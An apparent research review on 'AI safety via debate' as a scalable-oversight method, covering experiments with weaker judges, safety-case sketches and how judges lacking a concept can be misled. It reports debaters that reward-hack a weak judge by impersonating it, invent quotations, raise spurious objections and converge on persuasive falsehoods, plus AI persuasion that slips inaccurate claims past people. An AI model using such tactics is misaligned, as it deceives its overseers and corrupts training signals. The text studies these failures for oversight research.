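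Robust arguments are easier to check even without a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, prove that a person questioning one AI system can verify a long computation with few human judgments, provided that the result would still hold if a small fraction of the judgments behind it were wrong. Suppose a conclusion can be false only when more than 10% of the judgments behind it are wrong. If it is false, 29 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong judgment. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, because if the result depends on every judgment being right, somebody has to check them all.

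Chen and colleagues suggest making fragile tasks more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with careless mistakes, but not if everyone lacks the same concept. Similarly, if all 66 supporting papers in Li and colleagues' example rely on the same faulty instrument, a single error overturns the conclusion, and a judge who doesn't understand the instrument may not realise that the papers depend on it.

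## What experiments with weaker judges show

Experiments have measured how often a judge who is weaker than the debaters picks the right answer, whereas the theorems about long, fragile arguments take human judgment as given and concern how few judgments are enough. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI model argues for an answer unopposed. If a judge does better with debate than with consultancy, the disagreement helps beyond what the judge gains from hearing an expert.

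The meaning of a good result depends on why the judge is weaker. If the judge only lacks information that the debaters have, a good result shows that debaters can pass on facts. A judge who lacks a concept has something closer to an ability gap, which most of the early experiments did not include.

### Judges who have not seen the evidence

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a computer program as the judge, training it to recognise handwritten digits from a handful of pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image revealed pixels to support different digits, and this made the program more accurate. The program never had to follow an argument, so later researchers tested debates in text.

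Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people who had read a story debated in front of judges who had not, and quoted from it to support their answers. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but not when GPT-4 did the debating. Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debates between stronger models helped both people and weaker models find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

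Their comparison with consultancy had a flaw. Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 study, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge would do badly whenever a consultant argued for a wrong answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy. They also trained the debaters by having them debate copies of themselves. Verdicts still became more accurate as the debaters became more skilful.

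All these text experiments hid from the judge a story it could have understood. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate has a smaller advantage when the judge can read the story too. Part of the benefit therefore comes from debaters finding the relevant passage, which the judge can understand without learning a new concept.

### Judges who can see everything

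*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), extended the experiments to mathematics, programming and logic. The judge could see the whole problem, and debate's advantage over consultancy shrank. Debate was also little better than letting the judge answer alone, and it could make the judge less accurate if the debaters were much stronger.

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate does help such a judge. In their debates, a strong model solves a problem, a critic (the same model in another role) assesses whether the solution is right, and a weaker model gives the verdict. The consultancy version has no critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

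They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts every solution is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41 out of 100. The table's last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the solution itself.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Points gained from debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
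|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two results are consistent with no effect. The size of the gains depends partly on the prompt. With a simpler one, the gain for the larger Qwen models fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

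Gemini 3 Flash, the most encouraging case, could solve only one puzzle in eight. But checking a rule against a grid is much easier than finding the rule, and a critic helped the model recognise wrong solutions, for example by pointing to a grid that did not fit the proposed rule.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. With gpt-oss, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly stopped checking once a critic had spoken. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion and treat it as testimony, although it could solve 59% of the problems alone and so must often have been able to check.

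A judge who lacks a concept may have to rely on testimony, unless the debaters can offer a claim the judge can check. Critics of computer programs can often offer such a claim by giving an input that makes the program fail. So premise (3) is false for many of these problems, and the experiments do not show what happens when it is true.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions also held or failed together in every pairing, so the results cannot show whether either would be enough alone.

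Their method is also quite different from the original debate game, because the critic could agree with the solution. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post about similar experiments, called the method a "scaffolded grader" (a grader with extra help), and the experimenters agreed that it was not adversarial. In the three pairings that benefited, leaving out every round after the critic's opening statement changed at most 6% of verdicts. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the value of a second opinion, but very little about whether debaters can narrow a long dispute to a small claim.

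### Experts who can change their minds

The ability gap was wider in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, and the results for debate were worse. The researchers collected 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to a multiple-choice question and exactly one was right. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which are all sets of expert-level problems. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

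In the debates, each strong model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the alternative, called disagreement resolution, the two models looked for the source of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answers. The researchers also tried showing the judge two explanations that the models wrote without interacting.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
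| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate explanations | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better of the two models | 64.6% |

On average, the debates narrowed the choice to two answers but didn't help the judges tell which was right. The improvement seems large because the judges scored less than 20% alone, but a judge who tossed a coin between the two answers would have scored 50%. Two separate explanations were more useful than a debate.

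The averages obscure large differences between question sets. When GPT-4o-mini judged debates between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, it was right on 69% of the GPQA questions but only 33% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. The 33% is well below chance, so on the hardest questions the debater with the wrong answer usually convinced the judge.

Disagreement resolution did better than debate in ten of the twelve combinations of models and questions, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. In a further comparison with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, it beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from the conflict. This fits Irving's idea that debate needs a judge above some threshold of ability, though such small differences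 are weak evidence for a threshold.

The judge contributes little to the success of disagreement resolution. The two experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the answer they agreed on 605 times out of 607. If they agreed on the wrong answer, the judge almost never corrected the mistake. The method also assumes that the experts are honest, while debate is meant to get true answers from systems that may not be honest.

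### Training against a weaker judge

Most of these experiments test how well a judge does with debaters that were not trained against that judge. Such training gives debaters thousands of opportunities to learn what fools the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. One debater, Alice, wrote a solution, the other, Bob, argued that it was wrong, and the judge decided whether Alice's final answer was right. Neither the judge nor the debaters saw the answer key. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice with the same judge but without Bob.

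Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, which is an example of reward hacking. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob taking part, the judge's verdicts remained much more reliable, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded Alice according to the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures. The gain of two percentage points is small, but the researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate really had the higher peak. They care more that accuracy stayed near the peak afterwards, because someone without an answer key would not know when to stop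 training.

Training did not make Bob honest. Early on, he often admitted that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning and also quibbled about the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote at great length and won almost every time.

Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections, although the solutions still became more accurate.

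The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob began to invent quotations and to claim that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When the researchers let Alice reply, her solutions became nearly as accurate as they had been with the stronger judge and no reply. An extra round of debate can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge, at least on problems like these.

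Another of their tests comes closer to the worry about concepts. Bob learned to say accurately whether solutions were right when they trained him with the answer key, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy, so the result does not show that the judge lacked a concept. If a judge did lack one, an honest debater would have the same difficulty conveying the truth, and more training might not help.

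The ability gap in these experiments was modest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, and Alice started slightly below that level and later surpassed it.

### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human and AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 debated a copy of itself about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Each judge chose between two statements before and after the debate.

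People who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028). Those who questioned a consultant went from 51% to 49%. The percentages imply that the improvement comes from only about 90 of the study's 507 participants. It is also partly due to the low starting point. If 90 people guessed, their score would differ from 50% by at least 7.6 points about one time in six.

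Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confident verdicts were also more often right in general. Among people who judged alone or in panels, 61% of verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up 28% of the verdicts. A judge who followed Bowman's advice to withhold uncertain verdicts would therefore have made fewer mistakes but would have left most questions undecided.

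Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Many of the facts were probably in these models' training data, so they had less to learn from the debates and more correct answers that a debate could change to wrong ones.

The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They say their questions were hard because the content was unfamiliar, not because they required long chains of reasoning. The human results are therefore better evidence about whether debate can close a gap in information than a gap in ability, though Claude may also have been the better reasoner.

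### What happens as the gap widens

An experiment with one judge and one pair of debaters does not show how quickly oversight gets worse as the debaters improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. They gave each model one rating as an overseer, $E_G$, and another as the system trying to defeat oversight, $E_H$. The overseer's chance of winning is then

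$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer with a rating 400 points lower than its opponent's wins about one time in eleven.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In debates about TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. They expected the second result because both debaters improve together. They found the same pattern on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, the performance of judges and debaters changed little with general ability.

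Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance that a chain of models could successfully oversee a model whose general rating was 400 points higher than the weakest model's. In this chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one, and every check has to succeed. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape.

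Debate's large lead over the other methods is misleading because a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimate for debate is less than two percentage points better than guessing, and it comes from extending straight lines fitted to the data. Judges also could not see the source article when a question was based on one, so the curves mix the two kinds of gap.

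### Questions with an answer key

Experimenters can count a judge's mistakes only if they know the right answers. A program can test code, ARC-AGI-2 comes with solutions, and experts wrote and checked the questions in GPQA. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the experimenters abandoned three sets of programming and mathematics problems because the answers were not reliable enough.

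Some person or program could already settle every question in these experiments, so none of them tests a concept that no human can understand. But people can know an answer without understanding why it is right. For example, an AI system might use a concept that no human has grasped when it predicts which of two new alloys will crack first, and a laboratory could then test the alloys. Researchers could use debates about such predictions to learn whether a judge can benefit from a concept like that. These debates would not cover questions that no test can answer, such as whether a plan is unjust.

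Experimenters can already test debate on concepts beyond a particular judge's understanding. The existing studies don't quite do this, because they measure how often the judge fails but not why. Gemini 3 Flash may have failed at puzzles because it lacked a concept, but it may also have made careless mistakes or not searched for long enough.

### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

Using a small model as the judge lets researchers run thousands of debates cheaply and choose how large the ability gap is between judge and debaters. Kenton and colleagues also argue that this setup may be realistic, since a developer could use its previous model to judge the next one. The small model would then be the actual judge rather than a substitute for a person.

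A small model has an important weakness as a substitute for a human judge, because it has usually learned from much the same kind of text as the larger model. It will have seen most of the same vocabulary and may just use it less reliably. A person judging a far more capable AI system might instead reason carefully about a subject for which no human has the words. Kenton and colleagues accept that this gap could lead to different failures from the ones they observed.

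Using a small model as the judge could also make debate look worse than it would be with people. In these experiments the judge retains nothing from one debate to the next, while a person can spend months studying and get better at spotting tricks. Judging debates may also be an unfamiliar task for models that have mostly learned to answer questions directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found different results for human and AI judges, which is another reason for caution, although the people and the models also started with different knowledge.

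Small models are therefore more useful for discovering how debate can go wrong than for predicting how accurate human judges would be. If Bob can win by inventing quotations, designers should fix that whoever the judge is. But we can infer very little about how a physicist would score from a score of 49% for Gemma-3-4B and GPT-4o-mini.

### A closer test

A better experiment would first establish that the judge lacks a concept. Suppose the judge sees drawings of two tangled loops of string and has to say whether they are the same knot, meaning that someone could rearrange one into the other without cutting it. Experimenters can produce any number of such pairs with known answers by taking knots that mathematicians have already classified and tangling them further. They would give each judge definitions, worked examples, notes and plenty of time. Only judges who still did no better than chance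 on new pairs would go on to the debates.

The debaters would need training against these judges, with a larger reward for a successful lie than for a successful honest argument, as Irving proposed. Some disputes would break down into steps that the judge could check. For example, if the knots are the same, Alice can list the small moves that turn one drawing into the other, and the judge can check whichever move Bob disputes.

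If the knots are different, Alice can sometimes show this by colouring the strands of one drawing with three colours according to a simple rule, and challenging Bob to do the same with the other. The judge can check the colours at each crossing, but she also has to accept that rearranging the string never changes whether such a colouring is possible. This test doesn't work for some pairs of different knots, and Alice then needs a more difficult one.

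Varying the length of the debates would help distinguish premise (3) from (3′). If judges were at chance after short debates but did well after long ones, the obstacle would be length, as in (3′). If they stayed at chance no matter how long the debates were, that would support premise (3), although more skilful debaters might still find a breakdown. With about 200 pairs, experimenters would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing.

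Two comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. Mathematicians who understand knots could read the same debates, which would show whether the debates contained enough information to settle the question. Other judges could read versions with nonsense words in place of the technical terms. If they did as well as the original judges, the original judges must have been relying on the logic or tone of the arguments and not on any grasp of knots. Running the experiment with both people and small models would also test whether the models are a fair substitute for people.

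## What happens when a question lies beyond the judge

Suppose judges stay at chance on the knots however long the debates are. The effect on the AI system in training depends on how the debates fail. The debaters might admit that they can't settle the question in front of this judge. The judge's choices might be unrelated to the truth, so that honest debaters win half the time. Or the judge might pick the wrong side more than half the time, as GPT-4o-mini did on the hardest expert questions.

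Irving and colleagues write, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Users who accept a confident but false answer have no reason to wait or look elsewhere, as they could if they learned that the question was still open.

### Admitting that a question is open

Debaters will admit ignorance only if they can win by doing so. If the judge always prefers a definite answer, a debater who says "nobody can tell" will lose to one who makes something up. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to reward admissions of ignorance, but only when they are justified, since "nobody can tell" would otherwise be a safe reply to every question.

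In the debate about holidays, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that Alice could not counter. To counter it, she would have to name an advantage of Alaska that the judge could not weigh against it.

Irving and colleagues use games to show how a debater could prove that a question would take too long to settle. Suppose Alice and Bob have room for 100 moves, and Alice says the game will take longer than that to decide. They play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that they could settle the question. If he doesn't, Alice has shown that the result depends on later moves.

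Alice must do more than point out that the game *could* go on for a long time. In a smaller example with two players, Max wants a high final score and Min wants a low one. Max moves first, the debaters can play only two moves, and the question is whether perfect play leads to a score of 4 or less.

In one version of the game, Min can answer one of Max's two openings by moving directly to a score of 4, and the other by moving directly to a score of 2. Min can therefore prove that the score is at most 4 without using the game's longer lines of play, so a claim of ignorance would fail.

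In another version, Max has an opening move that leaves Min with two replies. One gives a score of 10, and the other leads to a third move, but the debate allows only two. Min wants to avoid 10, so Min chooses the second reply, and the debate ends there. The correct score is 5, but nobody can show this in two moves. Max can still win by showing that the answer takes more than two moves to reach.

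These proofs work because the judge can count moves and knows when a game is over, so they suit premise (3′), where the argument is too long. Under premise (3), the debate stalls because the judge can't assess a claim, and counting moves doesn't reveal this. Alice says the judge lacks a concept needed to assess the claim. Bob says the matter is simple and Alice is hiding behind jargon. A judge who lacks the concept may well find Bob more convincing.

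Alice could ask the judge to try twenty new pairs of knots with known answers. If the judge gets about ten right, Alice has good evidence that the judge can't tell knots apart. She couldn't do this for a dispute about whether a plan is unjust, because nobody could supply twenty answers that both debaters accept.

Debaters could admit ignorance too often or too rarely, and Irving and colleagues point out that people might notice only the first mistake. If Alice kept saying that nobody can tell, debate would be obviously useless. If she claims to know something she doesn't, Bob is supposed to win by pointing this out. When he can't convince the judge, the transcript contains a confident answer, a failed objection and a verdict for Alice, just as it would if the debate had reached the truth.

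### What training rewards

When the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, true and false answers win equally often, so training rewards neither honesty nor lying. It does reward whatever sways the judge, such as fluency or confidence. And if finding the true answer takes more work than making one up, any reward for saving effort favours making one up.

A judge who makes mistakes can still train honest debaters if she is right more often than she is wrong. If the honest side wins 60% of debates, debaters get more reward on average for being honest, and the judge's random mistakes cancel out over many debates. This takes more debates the closer her accuracy is to 50%, and at exactly 50% no number is enough. It takes about a hundred times as many debates to tell a judge from one who is guessing if she is right 51% of the time as it does if she is right 60% of the time.

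A biased judge does more damage. Suppose she prefers the simpler of two stories 70% of the time, whether or not it is true, and the true answer to some question is more complicated than a false one. The table shows Alice's chance of winning.

| | Bob gives the complicated truth | Bob gives the simple falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives the complicated truth | 50% | 30% |
| Alice gives the simple falsehood | 70% | 50% |

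Alice and Bob each do better by giving the falsehood, whatever the other does. The rules let them give the same answer, so training that works as intended will lead both of them to the falsehood. A user who then asks the question without a debate will get the falsehood almost every time, rather than 70% of the time, because a system trained this way learns to choose the answer more likely to win whenever it can.

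Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If the simple story is true for nine out of ten test questions, a system that always tells it will score 90%.

### Simple falsehoods

Hobbhahn raised this worry in *The limits of AI safety via debate*. Another of his six assumptions there was that a true concept is easier to explain than a flawed simple one. His examples of flawed ideas include the claims that rent control solves a housing crisis, that tariffs benefit a country's economy, and that autocrats act as they do only because they are evil. He thought each can be stated in a sentence, but people need some knowledge of economics or history to see why it is wrong. Choosing clever judges would not be enough, because even the cleverest people probably hold many intuitive beliefs that closer study would overturn.

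Shah replied that the opponent can point to something false that the simple story implies. Suppose Alice says that winter comes when the Earth is farthest from the Sun. Bob answers that the whole planet would then have winter at the same time, but Australia has summer in December. Alice can deny that her story implies a worldwide winter, insist that Australia has winter in December, argue that the correct explanation would not change the answer to the main question, or concede. The judge can check Australia's weather without learning anything about the tilt of the Earth's axis.

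Bob's reply works only if the judge can see both that the implication follows from Alice's story and that it is false. Suppose Alice says that a number is prime if it is odd, and Bob objects that 9 would then be prime. He is right, but a judge who can't grasp what a prime is can't tell that 9 isn't one. Bob needs an implication that the judge can test without the missing concept, and premise (3) is the claim that he won't have one for every question.

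Hobbhahn came to believe that lies were easier to refute than he had thought, but he remained less sure than Shah that debate would always reach the most rational answer. He found Shah's reply more plausible for well-intentioned judges with clear incentives than for the general public.

A dishonest debater can also point out gaps in a true explanation. A true explanation of something complicated usually leaves some details unresolved, and a judge who can't tell whether a gap disproves the explanation may reject both sides' accounts. She would then be back to guessing, unless she was willing to leave the question open.

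### Persuasion without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence about how well AI systems can change people's minds. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated.

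The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They did not improve significantly. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

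The participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the factual claims in the conversations. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The total number of claims best predicted a change of mind, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

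The experiments did not test debate. Each persuader worked without an opponent, nobody asked the participants to find out who was right, and a policy proposal has no established correct answer. The setup was closer to consultancy, and a good opponent might have exposed many of the false claims. But an opponent helps only if the judge can follow the objections. A judge who can't is in much the same position as these participants.

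Debate rules can reduce the AI systems' advantage. The systems normally wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited them to roughly the length and speed of the human debaters' messages, the systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Irving and colleagues had proposed short statements because they thought one short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous. But a word limit also burdens an honest debater if the truth takes longer to explain than the lie.

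When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Judges normally give a verdict right after the debate, when the effect is strongest. Making the judge wait might help, but the effect of a true argument could fade too.

### More judges and better judges

Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies for judges who believe what they want to hear, starting with a majority vote among randomly chosen people. By Condorcet's theorem, if eleven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 37% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 16%.

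Average accuracy can hide the questions on which voting does harm. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions. The remaining fifth depend on a concept that every judge lacks, and a tempting false answer leaves each judge right only 20% of the time on them. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall.

| Questions | One judge | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|
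| Ordinary (80%) | 70% | 92% |
| Missing concept (20%) | 20% | 1% |
| All | 60% | 74% |

On the questions that need the missing concept, an honest debater who wins one debate in five with a single judge wins only about one in a hundred when eleven judges vote. The vote still appears to be working, because the overall figures are almost the same as for eleven judges with independent mistakes.

Another remedy is to identify good judges and give them more weight. Irving and colleagues cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how prone people were to belief bias, and a study that linked resistance to the bias with the ability to think of alternative versions of a premise. They also suggest comparing each judge with a stronger signal, such as the majority's verdict. Using the majority's verdict would backfire in the example above, because someone who understood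 the missing concept would disagree with the majority on almost every question that needed it and would look like the worst judge on the panel.

Better instructions might help too. Irving and colleagues mention evidence that people do better on science tests when told to answer from what is known rather than what they personally believe. Some studies find that time pressure affects belief bias, and another finds that it does not. Judges might also improve with teaching or practice. All of these could make a judge fairer without giving her the missing concept.

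Giving the judge an AI assistant runs into the problem that Hackenburg and colleagues found. An assistant that explains the subject to her is another persuader without an opponent, and she may not notice when it is wrong. It is safer to give the assistant jobs whose results she can check. For example, it could put two uses of a word side by side when a debater uses the word in different senses in different parts of an argument, as could happen with "unique" in the dispute about functors. A judge who sees only the final claim would miss the change in meaning.

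### Teaching the judge a new concept

The most direct remedy is to teach the judge the missing concept. The best evidence that this can work for a concept found by a machine is the study of chess grandmasters published in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They did this without a starting list of ideas, and kept patterns that seemed new to human chess. The grandmasters learned from examples, so nobody had to put the concepts into words.

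Judging by their percentages, the four players together found the right move in 13 of 52 positions before the lesson and 24 of 52 afterwards. That is a substantial gain, but all four received the lesson, so there is no way to tell how much of it came from practice alone. They still missed more than half the moves. A debate judge has an easier task because she only has to choose between two answers, so even a partial grasp of a concept might be enough.

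The study was a favourable case in other ways too. The pupils were among the best players in the world and already knew nearly everything about chess that people can teach. AlphaZero was much stronger than any of them, so its moves could serve as the right answers. Schut and colleagues had also dropped the concepts that a second AI program couldn't learn, so the study doesn't show how many machine concepts are out of human reach. Nobody was trying to mislead the players, whereas in a debate, Bob could offer a rival lesson with carefully chosen examples that taught a false concept. The judge would need new cases with trustworthy answers to find out which lesson worked. In chess, she could have a strong program play out the position, but many subjects have no equivalent.

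### A safety case that depends on the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might make one for an AI system trained by debate. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also published the sketch as an online post.

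The research agent in the sketch works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and returns something like a research paper. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. Debaters who play this way give wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate will stay low while people use the system, because debate training continues.
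4. So few errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

UK AISI compares debate with an imaginary process that would write out every argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges about every path. This process would be impractical to run, but a good set of debate rules should give nearly the same answers with far less computation. The developer then has to argue that the process mostly gives true answers, and the judge matters most for this second claim. If every human judge lacks the same concept, the claim may be false, and debate could be wrong even if it reproduced the process's answers perfectly.

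UK AISI calls this requirement "good human input" and divides it in two. People's judgments must not be systematically wrong too often, and the AI model that stands in for them during training must not systematically misrepresent them. The sketch is concerned only with systematic errors because random ones should cancel out during training. This is reasonable for judges who are right more often than not. But when judges can only guess, their answers contain no information about the correct answer, even after the random errors cancel out.

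The proposed evidence would come from trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare people's verdicts with known answers, though success there might not carry over to other subjects. Where the answers aren't known, researchers could check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether people show known biases. They might still miss undiscovered biases, and UK AISI says it is hard to know how much systematic error is acceptable. A missing concept would be especially hard to find, because the researchers reviewing the verdicts might lack it too.

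The sketch reduces the problem by covering only questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments, so a dispute like the one about the height rule would not arise. UK AISI also suggests better tools for judges, research into how many judges to use and what kind, and rules that let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Blocking a claim is much like admitting ignorance and needs a similar safeguard, since a dishonest debater would benefit from blocking the claims that people judge well. Prover-estimator debate already withholds an answer when the argument is too fragile.

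The fourth claim depends on how errors are spread. Suppose a research paper involves 1,000 small decisions, the system gets 1% of them wrong, and it takes 100 wrong decisions to ruin the paper. If the errors are independent, a typical paper has about ten and almost none has 100. But the errors might all be in one paper in a hundred, on a subject the judge cannot assess. The average error rate would still be 1%, but every decision in that paper could be wrong. UK AISI's calculation allows for uncertainty about the error rate, so a developer could account for such a cluster, but only after suspecting that it exists.

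As an extra check, the developer would use a paper only if it passed several separate debates. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of exposing a false paper, only about one false paper in a thousand would pass ten debates. But if the judge lacks the concept needed to see the flaw, all ten debates may fail to expose it.

UK AISI does not think a developer could use the sketch to make a strong safety argument with current techniques, and it expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. It is tentatively optimistic that better procedures and debate rules can help.

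### Signs that a question is out of reach

Researchers can spot some warning signs without knowing the correct answer. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for her opinion after different statements in a debate. If each new statement still changes her mind near the end, the debate isn't working. Researchers could also repeat a debate in reverse speaking order. If whoever speaks last usually wins, the verdicts depend on speaking order rather than the answers.

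A judge who passes both tests might still be wrong. A judge who always prefers the simple story, for example, will settle on it early and choose it regardless of who speaks last. Only questions with known answers can distinguish a judge who is consistently right from one who is consistently misled, and the true answer to some of them must be the less appealing one.

To show that a class of questions is out of judges' reach, researchers would need to find that judges do no better than chance, even after lessons and longer debates, while people who understand the subject get the right answers from the same transcripts. This would be like the worst possible result of the knot experiment. Researchers couldn't compare these two groups on a subject that no human understands, because the second group wouldn't exist.

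Experiments in which a judge repeatedly fails can give strong evidence that a question is beyond the judge in practice, but only weaker evidence that it is beyond the judge in principle. A score of 50% on 200 questions is compatible with a true success rate of about 43% to 57%, and a judge at the top of that range might still be good enough to train honest debaters slowly. A longer debate might also have worked, even if the judge failed at every length tried.

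Irving and colleagues suggest that a developer may only need to know which questions people can't judge with confidence. The developer could then leave those questions out of training, so that bad verdicts don't reward false answers to them. But the system wouldn't learn the true answers this way, and users might still ask. The developer would have to hope that honesty learned on other questions carries over, or have the system decline to answer.
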